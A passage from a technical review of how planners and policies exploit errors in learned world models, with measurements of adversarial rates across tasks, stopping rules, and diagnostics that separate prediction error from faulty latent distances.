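When Lutter and colleagues ran the model on action sequences without any search, it predicted the ball's collisions with the cup. Only the planner found sequences for which the model predicted no collision. They place the weakness near abrupt changes in the motion, and their remarks on impossible states suggest how it arises. A collision reverses the ball's velocity almost instantly, and a tiny difference in the ball's path can decide whether it bounces or misses. A neural network replaces this jump with a steep but continuous transition, where it can predict states that never occur, such as a ball halfway into the wall. Because no recording includes such states, the model's next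 predictions are more or less arbitrary, and some of them put the ball in the cup.

An ordinary action sequence seldom enters this narrow zone, but a search over hundreds of sequences is much more likely to find one that does. Suppose one sequence in 1,000 gets the ball through the wall. A developer who checks 20 ordinary rollouts has a 2 percent chance of seeing the fault. A search with 200 independent samples has an 18 percent chance of drawing at least one such sequence, and ten searches with fresh samples have an 86 percent chance.

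This may also explain an odd result about the time step. The planner did well on the cup task only when each prediction covered 1/25 to 1/20 of a second, although the prediction error was about ten times as large as with steps of 1/50 of a second. Lutter and colleagues reason that the path after a bounce need not be precise, as long as the ball cannot get through. Longer steps also mean fewer predictions per plan, so the search may have fewer errors to combine.

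The humanoid failed differently. Its model made visibly wrong predictions even without a search, and the planner found actions that the model predicted would make the body float in mid-air. Standing up is a reachable goal, but the predicted route to it went through a state that no action can produce.

Lutter and colleagues also compared the reward the planner predicted at each time step with the reward it obtained. With the true simulator, the planner rarely overestimated the reward. With the learned models it often did, and for the humanoid it did at almost every step. On the other four tasks, the most common difference was zero. Exploitation was more common in the finger and cup tasks, in which two moving bodies touch, than in the rest. These errors occurred even though the learned models were ensembles, a common safeguard against them.

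Frequent optimism therefore reduced reward only slightly on those four tasks. Replanning is a likely reason, because the planner discards most of each plan within a hundredth of a second. Replanning gives less protection to the latent planners described earlier, some of which execute 25 actions before they search again.

### A model altered to fail

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) built a counterexample to show that a low average error does not guarantee good plans, as the previous section argued. They started with a trained Cartpole model with which a CEM planner earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180. The model outputs a probability distribution over the next state, and its likelihood measures how much probability it gives to the states that actually followed. They then used an optimizer to change only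 the last layer of the network, about 1 percent of its parameters. The optimizer tried to lower the planner's reward, with a large penalty if the likelihood on held-out data dropped.

The average reward over five trials fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. Along an expert's trajectory, the plans made with the original and altered models looked similar except for a peak at step 25. A small local change was enough to ruin control without lowering the usual validation score.

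In this experiment, the optimizer changed the model rather than the plan. The result shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. It also isn't direct evidence of optimism, because the altered model may have underrated good plans rather than overrated bad ones.

Evidence from ordinary training is milder. Lambert and colleagues compared likelihood and reward for 1,000 Cartpole models and 2,400 Half-cheetah models. Models with higher likelihood on expert trajectories tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data spread over the whole state space. For some Cartpole models, reward peaked and then declined during training while validation error was still falling.

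### A policy that cheats its simulator

Developers can also train a policy, a function that maps the current state to an action, inside a learned model. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, did this with a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs. Their model, an early latent world model, compressed each image to 64 numbers and predicted a distribution over the next 64, as well as whether the player would die. A decoder could turn the predictions back into pictures, so here too people could watch the imagined game. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the policy's 1,088 parameters to improve survival inside the model.

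In early experiments, the policy learned movements that sometimes kept the predicted monsters from ever firing. When a fireball began to form, the player's movements could make it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of unexpected solutions found by learning systems, groups this case with agents that exploited bugs in hand-written physics engines.

Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's errors harder to exploit by raising its temperature. This temperature controls the randomness of the model's predictions and is unrelated to the temperature in MPPI. The table gives the average number of steps survived, out of a maximum of 2,100.

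| Temperature | In the model | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random policy | – | 210 |

*World Models* (the longer 2018 paper, not the 2026 survey of the same name) explains that at a temperature of 0.1, the monsters fail to fire whatever the player does. Almost any policy therefore gets a near-perfect score, so the search did not have to find the error, even though the first row looks like the most extreme exploitation. The same error may explain the nearly identical scores at 0.5. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation, but the paper does not report how often they occurred. At 1.15 the model was harder than the game, and the policy did better in the actual game than in training.

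Model errors affect a policy and an online planner differently. Policy training fits one set of parameters to many imagined episodes, so it mostly rewards exploiting errors in ways that work repeatedly. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that works once, from the present state, so it can exploit an error that exists only there. A developer can test a finished policy in the real environment before it is used, but can test a planner's behaviour only on sample problems, because each new plan is computed while the robot is running.

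Using a learned model does not always lead to exploitation. In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), Janner, Fu and colleagues trained policies on short imagined sequences that started from real recorded states. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, returns (total rewards) under the model correlated highly with returns in the simulator. Across their tasks, the model tended to underestimate the simulator return. They attribute these results to the short sequences, which give errors little room to accumulate.

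*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) combined the two approaches. A trained policy proposes five plans, and the planner improves each with a single gradient step before the robot executes one action and plans again. On Acrobot, a two-link pendulum seen through a camera, the differences between predicted and actual returns were small. Spieler and Behnke suggest that the short horizon and constant replanning kept them small. This is compatible with the result from Boney and colleagues, whose reactor search took 10,000 gradient steps over a 300-step plan, because gradient search exploits a model more when it runs for longer and the controller has no chance to correct the plan.

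### Rates, images and unreachable goals

None of the early studies counted how many planning problems ended in a false prediction of success. They report rewards summed over hundreds of steps, with no threshold separating success from failure. A return of 10,955 on Half-cheetah could come from a runner that loses a little speed at every step or from one that runs well and occasionally falls. Lutter and colleagues' comparison of expected and obtained rewards comes closest to a rate of false predictions, but it is measured per time step, and one trial contains many searches.

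Except for the Doom model, the models from 2018 to 2021 used physical measurements rather than images, so the studies provide no evidence about encoders that confuse the goal with another scene. Lutter and colleagues left the extension to high-dimensional observations for future work.

No study gave its planner an unreachable goal. Lambert and colleagues came nearest in an appendix that moved the cart's target away from the centre of the track. Control got worse as the target moved into regions with little training data, but the cart could presumably still reach it. A simple test would have been to give the reactor's planner a target product rate beyond the plant's capacity. The predicted cost would then have shown whether 10,000 iterations were enough to find a plan that seemed to reach the target.

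## How often a search ends in a false prediction of success

To count false predictions of success, researchers have to execute plans and check where they lead, which is easy in a simulator. Tian and colleagues executed the plan after every iteration of a search instead of only at the end. Their results show how often the final plan fails and whether the search had found a working plan earlier and then replaced it with a worse one.

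The word "adversarial" comes from image classification. An optimizer can alter an image until a classifier labels it a cat with almost complete confidence, although a person would see only coloured blocks. A planner can go wrong in the same way when it alters actions to lower a predicted cost.

### Counting the problems a search solves and then loses

Tian and colleagues first tested DINO-WM on Wall, with 148 start-goal pairs, and LeWM on Cube and TwoRoom, with 200 pairs each. CEM ran for 30 iterations with the usual 300 samples. After each iteration, they reset the simulator to the start state and ran the whole current plan, the mean of the sampling distribution, without replanning. Each problem therefore has 30 outcomes, each with a predicted and a true cost.

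A problem counts as solved if the plan from at least one iteration reaches the goal. The adversarial rate is the share of solved problems in which the final plan fails to reach the goal. On Wall, 122 of the 148 problems counted as solved, and the final plan failed in 64 of them, an adversarial rate of 52 percent. The final plan reached the goal in the other 58, or 39 percent of all 148 problems.

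This calculation sets no threshold for the predicted cost, so a high rate does not by itself prove that the model predicted success. Two other measurements make it likely that it did. The searches lowered the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200 on the three tasks. A failing final plan could be compared with an earlier successful one on 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems, and the failing plan had the lower predicted cost every time.

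The rate excludes the remaining 26 Wall problems because no iteration solved them. Their final plans failed too and may also have had low predicted costs. Altogether, 90 of the 148 final plans failed.

The adversarial rate can also be high when success hardly declines. A problem counts as solved even if only one plan in 30 happened to reach the goal. On Cube, the search solved 152 of the 200 problems (76 percent) in at least one iteration, but the best single iteration solved 68 percent and the final one 64 percent. The adversarial rate was 16 percent, although success fell only 4 percentage points between those two iterations, because the search gained some problems while it lost others.

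### The decline on Wall

On Wall, success rose to 0.56 after 11 iterations and fell to 0.39 after 30. When Tian and colleagues continued the search to 60 iterations, success fell to 0.28. The median predicted cost kept falling, while the median true cost rose after iteration 11. Tripling the samples to 900 per iteration did not prevent the decline. Success after 30 iterations was then 0.45, not significantly better than with 300 samples.

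They executed 50 candidates from a single iteration and compared the predicted costs with the true ones to see what the search was selecting. At iteration 10, on average 85 percent of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates reflected a difference in true cost, and the rest was model error. At iteration 20, only 44 percent reflected a difference in true cost.

The theory predicts this fall in the real share for late iterations. If the errors are independent of the true costs, the formula s²/(s² + σ²) also gives the ratio of the two spreads. A share of 85 percent means that the candidates' true costs vary about 2.4 times as much as the model's errors, and 44 percent means that they vary only 0.9 times as much, so by iteration 20 the planner was choosing between candidates mainly on the basis of the model's errors.

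Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* that the Wall benchmark's official search runs for 10 iterations, so it stops just before the decline begins. The 52 percent figure therefore applies when a user runs the planner for three times the usual number of iterations, which many people would expect to help.

### A fault in the recorded positions

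Tian and colleagues traced the high rate on Wall to an error in the training data. For each unit of action, the dot moves two units in the recorded images but only one in the stored positions. DINO-WM uses both and learned both rates, so it underestimates by half how far an action changes the dot's position.

Suppose the goal is 20 units away. Actions that add up to 10 take the dot to the goal, and the model can predict the correct image. But it predicts that the position has changed by only 10, so the part of the cost that compares positions stays high. Larger actions lower that part. They should also make the predicted image match the goal image less well, because the dot would overshoot, but the model may fail to predict this for actions larger than any in its training data. The plans that failed did use actions that were too large, but it is an inference that the model failed to predict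 the overshoot in the image.

The validation loss looked normal, presumably because the validation data contain the same contradiction. To test the explanation, Tian and colleagues trained the model further on positions corrected with the simulator. The adversarial rate fell from 52 to 5 percent, and the success of the final plan rose from 0.39 to 0.82. Reading the positions from the images instead gave a rate of 3 percent and a success of 0.85. Further training alone does not explain the improvement, because on a set of 50 problems the same training reached a success of 0.84 with corrected positions and only 0.42 with the original ones.

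The clearest case of model exploitation in a latent planner therefore comes from a fault that a careful developer could remove. It provides little evidence of how often planners exploit models trained on sound data, but it shows that a search can find a systematic error that the validation loss misses. A robot with a miscalibrated joint sensor could produce recordings with a similar contradiction.

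### Thirteen combinations of model, task and planner

The researchers ran the same test on other combinations, all with reachable goals, to see how far the result extends. PointMaze is another navigation task. For MPPI, they executed the weighted mean plan.

| Task | Planner | World model | Adversarial rate | Solved problems that the final plan fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI | DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
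| Wall | CEM | DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher | CEM | LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall | MPPI | JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube | MPPI | LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM | LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| Wall | CEM | JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| PushT | CEM | LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| TwoRoom | CEM | LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI | LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PushT | CEM | JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
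| PushT | CEM | DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | CEM | DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

Tian and colleagues divide the table after the seventh row. The first seven combinations lose 14 to 68 percent of the problems they solve, and the other six lose at most 8 percent. The dividing line is uncertain because the plausible ranges for the results closest to it overlap. With 15 failures among 104 problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 22 percent, and with 15 among 178, from 5 to 13 percent. A result of 0 in 46 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent. However, the ten combinations that had separate sets of problems fell into the same groups on those sets.

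Wall accounts for four of the seven high rates, including the two highest. The median rate is 14 percent across all thirteen combinations and 7 percent across the nine without Wall. The known fault in Wall's data therefore raises the overall median, but planners also exploit model errors in Cube and Reacher, which do not have this fault.

On Cube, both planners lost about a sixth of the problems they had solved, although only 3 percent of CEM's actions were outside the range of the training data. When the size of the actions was limited, the rate was still 16 percent. The model apparently mispredicts some combinations of individually ordinary actions.

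The 47 percent on Reacher is harder to interpret, because no one has traced its cause. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, success on Reacher levelled off instead of falling as the search got longer, but their agent replanned after every block of actions. Single searches may really get worse on this task, or many plans may end close to the border between success and failure and cross it from one iteration to the next. Measuring the success rate after each iteration of a single search would help distinguish these explanations.

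A lower validation loss did not lower the adversarial rate on TwoRoom. Tian and colleagues recalculated some normalization constants in the LeWM model, which cut its validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012. CEM's adversarial rate went from 7 to 10 percent. The difference is only a few problems, so it does not show that the better model was easier to exploit, but a fivefold reduction in average error did not eliminate false predictions of success.

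Jia and colleagues widened the search instead of lengthening it, giving CEM four times as many samples on PushT and on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. On PushT, problems with larger drops in predicted cost also tended to have larger drops in true cost, with rank correlations of 0.51 for DINO-WM and 0.24 for JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, the wider search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 problems, but the correlations were −0.10 and −0.02. The number of solved problems went from 45 to 43 with DINO-WM and from 27 to 34 with JEPA-WM, and the second change could easily be due to chance. Exploitation may therefore also be common on Metaworld, which is missing from the table.

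Their results on Wall suggest the opposite. With DINO-WM, 10 elites and a slightly longer plan, CEM solved 39 of 64 problems after 30 iterations. In 19 of the 25 failures, the model predicted a lower cost for a known route through the door than for any plan in the final population, so the search had missed a good plan. The share of failures on Wall that comes from exploitation seems to depend on the search settings or the choice of problems, even with the same type of model.

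### Why a stalled cost is a poor stopping signal

To stop the search when success peaks, at iteration 11 here, a robot would have to detect the peak without a simulator. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it can use the predicted cost to do so. They ran DINO-WM on Wall from five sets of 50 starts and found nearly the same curve as Tian and colleagues, with 57.6 percent success at iteration 11 and 35.6 percent at iteration 30.

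The stopping rule ends the search when a smoothed average of the elites' predicted costs improves by less than 1 percent per iteration for two iterations in a row. On Wall, it stopped the search after 29.04 iterations on average, with a success rate of 36.4 percent. The predicted cost kept falling long after the success rate had peaked, so the rule did not stop the search near the peak. With a threshold of 0.3 percent, the search ran even longer.

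The rule saves time when extra iterations are harmless. On PushT with DINO-WM, it used 26.4 iterations instead of 30 and kept success at 85.2 percent. With LeWM, success also levelled off on TwoRoom, PushT and Reacher. Cube was again an exception: in one comparison with 150 episodes per setting, success was 71.3 percent with 10 iterations and 61.0 percent with 30. Here too, the rule usually stopped close to iteration 30.

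Zhang and colleagues prove that no rule for detecting a stall can always find the best stopping point if it uses only the sequence of predicted costs. Their proof uses two problems that produce the same sequence. In the first, the chance of success is highest from iteration a until it drops at a later iteration b. In the second, it improves only at iteration b. Any fixed rule stops both searches at the same iteration. Stopping before b misses the improvement in the second problem, and continuing to b incurs the drop in the first. Choosing the stopping point at random can only halve the worst-case loss, so if each mistake lowers the chance of success by 0.2, the worst case is still an average loss of 0.1.

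The earlier example with a ledge at position 1 and a goal at 1.5 shows how such a pair can arise. The recordings stop at the ledge, so the search produces the same predicted costs whether or not there is a drop beyond it. The planner should stop at a = 1 if there is a drop and continue to a = 1.5 if there isn't, so the predicted costs alone can't determine which it should do.

The proof concerns the worst case and does not show that two problems on Wall or Cube ever give identical sequences. A rule could still work on average if costs and success were related in a known way, but finding that relation requires executing some plans.

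*When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) changed the length of one search and kept the rest of each trial the same, whereas the curves so far compare averages over many problems. The planner was a small network that uses gradients from LeWM to improve a PushT plan. After ten actions that were the same in all three versions of a case, it made 4, 8 or 12 updates in the next search and 8 in every later one. Out of 16 cases, it succeeded in 9 with 4 updates, 8 with 8 updates and 7 with 12 updates. No case that failed with fewer updates succeeded with more.

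Both losses occurred in the same scene, with two related predictors. With one of them, increasing the updates from 4 to 8 lowered the predicted cost from 19.7 to 10.3, but the trial failed instead of succeeding. Only that search was changed, so the extra updates must have led to the failure, and the later searches did not correct it. One scene out of eight is far too little data to estimate a rate. Chen also notes that the distance measure or the later decisions could be responsible, rather than wrong predictions.

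### Gradient search in a simulated maze

Liu and colleagues applied the same kind of test to gradient search in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot walks through a simulated maze. The world model plans on three time scales. The upper levels choose intermediate targets in latent space, called subgoals, and the lowest level chooses the robot's actions. At 720 saved moments, they fixed the subgoal, executed the first 5 or 10 actions of each plan, and measured the remaining squared latent distance to the subgoal.

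This executed error was 25.3 before the first gradient step, 23.0 after 10 steps, 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90. Optimism (executed error minus predicted error) rose from 8.6 to 16.7. If those two values are from the start and end of the search, the predicted error fell by 10.0, from 16.7 to 6.7, while the executed error fell by only 1.9, about a fifth as much. Almost all of the drop in executed error came in the first 10 steps.

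The last 60 steps raised the executed error by only 0.6, much less than on Wall, so they mainly wasted computing time and made the prediction less trustworthy. The test also covers only a short stretch of movement, after which the planner would normally search again.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the model could still distinguish good plans from bad ones. At each of 300 saved moments, they collected eight plans from each of three sources and executed all 24 from that state. The sources were eight separate gradient searches, recorded actions from similar starting states, and a network trained to propose actions for a given state and goal.

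| Source of the plans | Rank correlation of predicted and executed error | How often the model picked the best of eight | Executed error of its choice | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Proposal network | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

A random choice would find the best plan 12.5 percent of the time, so the model's ranking of the optimized plans was useless. The model ranked the other plans much better than chance. Its errors depend strongly on where the plans come from, and a developer who tests the ranking only on recorded actions would overestimate its accuracy.

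Some of the difference may have a harmless cause. Each of the eight optimized plans was the top-scoring plan from its own search, so they were probably similar in quality, and near ties are hard to rank even for a good model. But this would not explain an average optimism of 17.4. The search was still of some use, since the plan chosen from its results ended closer to the subgoal than the one chosen from the recordings, which the researchers had matched to the starting state but not to the goal.

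The results also depended heavily on chance. Three runs of the gradient planner on the same 50 tasks, with different random starting plans, solved 68, 80 and 68 percent. Of the 50 tasks, 46 were solved in at least one run, and 24 were solved in some runs but not others. On those 24 tasks, 2.3 percent of the top-level subgoals in failed runs corresponded to positions inside a wall, compared with 0.9 percent in successful runs. A planner with several levels can thus set an unreachable subgoal even when the user's goal is reachable.

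### CEM, MPPI and gradient search compared

Researchers have described CEM as fairly robust to model errors, partly because of an experiment in which Agrawal and colleagues planned with DINO-WM on 50 PointMaze problems. The difference between true and predicted cost grew steadily during gradient search but stayed close to zero with CEM. Tian and colleagues also found no adversarial plans with CEM on this task. However, CEM happens to work very well on PointMaze, and the losses on Wall, Cube and Reacher show that this robustness does not carry over to every task.

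MPPI was also no safer than CEM in the four combinations of model and task where Tian and colleagues tried both. Its adversarial rate was 68 percent against CEM's 52 percent and 32 against 14 percent on Wall, 17 against 16 percent on Cube, and 7 percent for both on TwoRoom.

How a planner chooses the plan it returns may matter as much as how it searches. CEM returns an average of many good candidates, which tends to cancel errors that favour a particular candidate. Other planners return the single candidate with the lowest predicted cost, which is more exposed to the optimizer's curse. Yin and colleagues compared CEM with one of these planners, NG, on 24 PushT problems with JEPA-WM. CEM had a median predicted cost of 0.089 and a median true cost of 0.147, while NG had medians of 0.123 and 0.278.

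The difference between CEM and NG grew when both planners repeated each sampled action five times, so that every five-action block moved in one direction. CEM had a predicted cost of 0.075 and a true cost of 0.081, and solved 21 problems. NG had a predicted cost of 0.132 and a true cost of 0.535, and solved 6. In NG's plans, 35 percent of the five-action moves were larger than any in the training data, compared with under 1 percent in CEM's. The comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging, because NG also samples differently from CEM, but it does show that a single extreme sample can lead a plan into a region where the model is wrong.

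Gradient search often does worse than sampling, but a low success rate does not prove that the planner exploited the model's errors. In *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026), a basic gradient planner with default settings solved only 2.5 to 32 percent of problems on four LeWM tasks. It had only 30 steps and may have failed to find plans with a low predicted cost. Determining whether it did would require comparing predicted and true costs.

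*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared gradient-based and sampling planners and found hardly any difference in how much they overestimated reward. Its gradient-based planner repeatedly solves a simplified version of the problem. Depending on the planner, the predicted reward exceeded the received reward by 2.05 to 2.19 with a horizon of 10 steps, and by 2.41 to 2.56 with 30 steps. Much of this excess probably came from a separate estimate of future reward, which all the planners shared and which the researchers had deliberately trained towards favourable outcomes.

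These studies use different models, tasks and search lengths, so they do not support a general ranking of the three methods. The evidence that predictions grow more optimistic as the search continues is clearest for gradient search. CEM and MPPI had the highest measured adversarial rates, but no one has reported that rate for gradient search on the same problems.

### What the rate leaves out when a goal is unreachable

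The adversarial rate includes only problems that some plan has solved. No iteration can solve a problem whose goal is unreachable, so the rate excludes these problems. If every goal in a set is unreachable, the denominator is zero and the rate is undefined. Adding 100 unreachable goals to the 148 Wall problems would leave CEM's rate at 52 percent, even if all 100 searches ended with a predicted cost close to zero.

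A test for unreachable goals needs a threshold on the predicted cost. A researcher could set it so that most successful plans on reachable goals have true costs below it, then count the searches whose final plan has a predicted cost below the threshold but a true cost above it. That count would also include reachable problems that no iteration solved, such as the 26 on Wall.

The measured rates cannot be used as the rate for unreachable goals, which could be higher or lower than the rate on Wall. For the reasons given earlier, false predictions should be more common when no genuine plan exists, but rarer when the goal is far away.

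## Telling model error from a poor distance measure or a weak search

The adversarial rate does not show why a plan failed. On Cube, for example, the model may have mispredicted where the cube would end up, or it may have predicted correctly but the encoder placed an image of a misplaced cube close to the goal image. To tell these cases apart, researchers execute several plans from the same simulator state or replace only one component. All of these experiments use reachable goals.

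### Executing every candidate from the same state

An ordinary trial shows the outcome of only one plan. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* describes a test that shows the outcomes of 300 plans from exactly the same start:

1. Save the complete state of the simulator, including velocities and contacts that a single image does not show.
2. Take 300 candidates from the last iteration of a CEM search and compute the predicted cost of each.
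3. Restore the saved state, execute one candidate, and record the final image and the positions of the objects. Repeat this for all 300.
4. Encode each final image and compute its distance to the goal, which is the candidate's true cost.
5. Compute each candidate's physical error, such as the distance between the cube and its goal position.
6. Rank the candidates by predicted cost, by true cost and by physical error, and compare the rankings.

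The simulator must restore the state exactly, or the outcomes could differ for reasons unrelated to the actions. *MA-WAM* (2026), which applies the same design to several simulated agents at once, checks this by executing a candidate again from the restored state and requiring that it earn exactly the same reward.

If the true cost ranks the outcomes well but the predicted cost does not, the problem is in the predictor. If the true cost also ranks them badly, the problem is in the encoder or the distance measure, and better predictions alone would not fix the ranking. *CARE-WM* (2026) makes the same distinction with three rank correlations, one for each pair of rankings.

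For LeWM, the average correlations over 64 starts per task were as follows.

| Task | Predicted cost with physical error | True cost with physical error |
|---|---|---|
| PushT | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| TwoRoom | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Reacher | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| Cube | 0.02 | 0.03 |

On Reacher, the true cost ranks the outcomes almost perfectly, so nearly all of the loss comes from prediction errors. On PushT, prediction errors cause a large loss and the distance measure causes a smaller one. On Cube, the true cost ranks the outcomes no better than chance. Tests with four other types of model showed the same pattern on PushT and Cube. The Cube correlations stayed near zero even on the 155 starts where all 300 outcomes were physically different, so ties do not explain that result.

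All the candidates come from the last iteration, where near ties are common. The same LeWM planner succeeded in 64 percent of its Cube trials, so its cost may be more useful earlier in the search. The four other models scored plans from LeWM's search. Their own searches might have found plans that exploit their particular errors, so the test could understate the problem for them.

The test also shows which prediction errors matter. For DINO-WM on Reacher, correcting the part of the error that all candidates share removed 92 percent of the squared error but left the rank correlation at about 0.63. Correcting only the part that differs between candidates removed 8 percent of the squared error and raised the correlation to 0.84. But with LeWM on PushT and Reacher, correcting the shared part led to plans that performed better when executed.

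Both results are possible because an error shared by all predicted latent states need not cancel out of the costs. Suppose two plans really end at 1 and −2 and the goal is 0, so the first plan is closer. If the model adds 1.5 to both predictions, they become 2.5 and −0.5, and the second plan looks closer.

### Rank agreement on random plans

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, turn rank agreement into a standard measure, Plan-Real Spearman. For each of 30 pairs of start and goal, they draw 64 random plans from CEM's initial distribution and compute the rank correlation between predicted cost and physical distance to the goal. They then average the 30 results. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Prediction errors and faults in the distance measure can both lower the score, so a low score does not show which is responsible.

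They also prove when a ranking must be right. Let μ and L be the smallest and largest factors by which the encoder stretches physical distances, and let ε be the largest prediction error. If plan i ends at physical distance dᵢ from the goal and plan j at dⱼ, the unsquared latent cost must rank i ahead of j whenever

μ·dⱼ > L·dᵢ + 2ε.

With μ = 1, L = 2, ε = 0.5 and dᵢ = 1, the guarantee covers any competing plan that ends more than 3 units from the goal. With perfect predictions, it covers any that ends more than 2 units away. Candidates late in a search are often closer together than that. If the encoder gives a misplaced scene the same latent state as the goal, μ is 0 and the guarantee covers no competing plans.

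On PushT, LeWM had a rank agreement of 0.28 and succeeded in 49.3 percent of trials. Wang and colleagues also trained the model to infer the action between two latent states, which raised agreement to 0.42 and success to 64.0 percent. Training it to infer the demonstrated action from the current state and the goal as well raised success to 92.7 percent, but agreement barely changed, at 0.41. Two models can thus rank random plans about equally well and differ by almost 29 points in success. One possible reason is that CEM soon moves on to plans unlike the random ones. Wang and colleagues also define CEM-stage Spearman, which repeats the test halfway through the search and on the final elites.

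A correlation near zero may also mean that the plans' real costs barely differed, leaving nothing to rank. Wang and colleagues left Cube out of one comparison because random arm movements rarely touch the cube. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026), a modified LeWM reached a correlation of 0.84 in easy scenes, where the real costs of the plans varied by 145 pixels, against −0.02 for the plain model. In harder scenes, where 25 actions moved the object by a median of 2.6 pixels, the modified model's correlation fell to 0.12.

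Rank correlation weights all candidates equally, although the planner executes only one of them. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) therefore uses normalised regret, which is the selected candidate's real cost minus the lowest real cost, divided by the average real cost minus the lowest. If the average is 10, the lowest is 2 and the selected candidate's cost is 4, the regret is 0.25. Regret is 0 for the best candidate and averages 1 for random selection.

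### Sorting a failed plan by three numbers

Individual failures show the causes more concretely. In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) restored the simulator for failed LeWM trials on Cube and executed other candidates from the same search.

In one trial, the predicted cost was 2.87 for CEM's plan and 55.00 for an alternative. When executed, CEM's plan failed with a true cost of 227.16, while the alternative succeeded with a true cost of 81.32. The encoder ranked the real outcomes correctly, but the predictor reversed the ranking. Optimism, the true cost minus the predicted cost, was about 224 for the failed plan and 26 for the alternative.

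In another trial, the failure came from the distance measure. CEM's plan left the cube 10.00 cm from its goal, while an alternative plan brought it to within 1.49 cm, well inside the 4 cm that count as success. But the failed outcome had the lower true cost, 207.37 against 345.24, so a planner with perfect predictions would still have chosen the failed plan over this alternative.

Zeng and colleagues picked these trials as illustrations, so the trials do not show how often each fault occurs. Their two broader measurements suggest that both faults are common on Cube. When they compared a scene with one physically similar scene and one very different scene, LeWM's encoder placed the different one at least as close in 45.5 percent of cases, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. They also tested whether the model preserves the differences between the outcomes of different actions. When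 the encoder ordered two such differences correctly, the predictor got the order wrong in 14.5 percent of cases.

A developer can classify a failure by the plan's predicted cost, its true cost and the physical distance left to the goal. In an invented example, a plan leaves a cube 10 cm from its goal. The task requires the cube to be within 4 cm, and successful plans almost always have true costs below 20. The first row of the table shows what the developer measured, and the other two show how different costs would have changed the diagnosis.

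| Predicted cost | True cost | Physical distance | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 10 cm | The model wrongly predicted success. |
| 5 | 8 | 10 cm | The encoder hardly distinguishes this outcome from the goal. |
| 180 | 200 | 10 cm | The model did not predict success, so the cause lies elsewhere. |

In the first row, the plan's optimism is 195. The outcome was also bad by physical distance, so the high true cost is justified and the prediction was wrong. In the second row, the optimism is only 3, and the failure is visible only in the physical distance.

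Interpreting the third row also requires the predicted cost of a plan known to work. If that cost is below 180, the search missed a plan with a lower predicted cost. If it is above 180, the model underrates the working plan. When the goal is unreachable, no plan works, and a high predicted cost is correct.

The diagnosis also depends on a threshold that separates good outcomes from bad ones, and for some encoders there may not be one. In the two Cube trials, the successful plans had true costs of about 81 and 345 and the failed plans about 207 and 227, so no single threshold separates them.

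### Distances that mislead a planner with good predictions

The clearest evidence for a faulty distance measure comes from experiments that change only that measure. Singh (2026, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*) tested a reproduction of LeWM on TwoRoom with goals 100 recorded steps away. With the usual squared latent distance, the planner reached 13 of 50 goals. Singh then replaced the distance with a small network trained to estimate how many steps separate two images, keeping the same encoder, predictor and CEM search. With this change, the planner reached 49 of the 50 goals.

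The latent distance failed because it stops growing far from the goal. Its average rose from 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart to 20.0 at 60 to 80 units and 20.7 at 100 to 120 units, then fell to 19.9 beyond 150 units. A planner far from the goal can therefore reduce the latent distance by moving further away. In 26 of the 37 failures, the dot ended up further from the goal than it started. The latent distance also did not account for the wall. For positions equally far apart, it was 4 percent smaller on average when the wall lay between them, whereas the learned estimate was 24 percent larger.

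Singh concludes that the predictor was not the bottleneck, since its error 75 steps ahead was only 19 percent of the error from assuming that nothing moves. But that test used recorded actions, and a planner may choose others. The 98 percent success rate is better evidence, because it shows that the same predictor was accurate enough for the plans chosen with the new distance.

With the weights LeWM's developers released, the learned estimate raised success only from 14 to 34 percent, while a simpler distance between decoded positions raised it to 70 percent. Singh attributes the difference to prediction error, saying the learned estimate was unreliable on the less accurate latent states this predictor produced. Singh also reports that success across four trained models rises as their prediction accuracy falls. The listed figures do not support this, since the model with the middle prediction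 error had the lowest success. The study covers one environment, with one training run per model.

In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) found the same effect with another encoder. They trained a small network to adjust the latent states before the planner compares them with the goal. Success rose from 54 to 98 percent on DotWall, another two-room task, and from 82 to 96 percent on PointMaze. On DotWall, most of the improvement came from goals in the other room, where the planner reached 24 of 25, up from 6.

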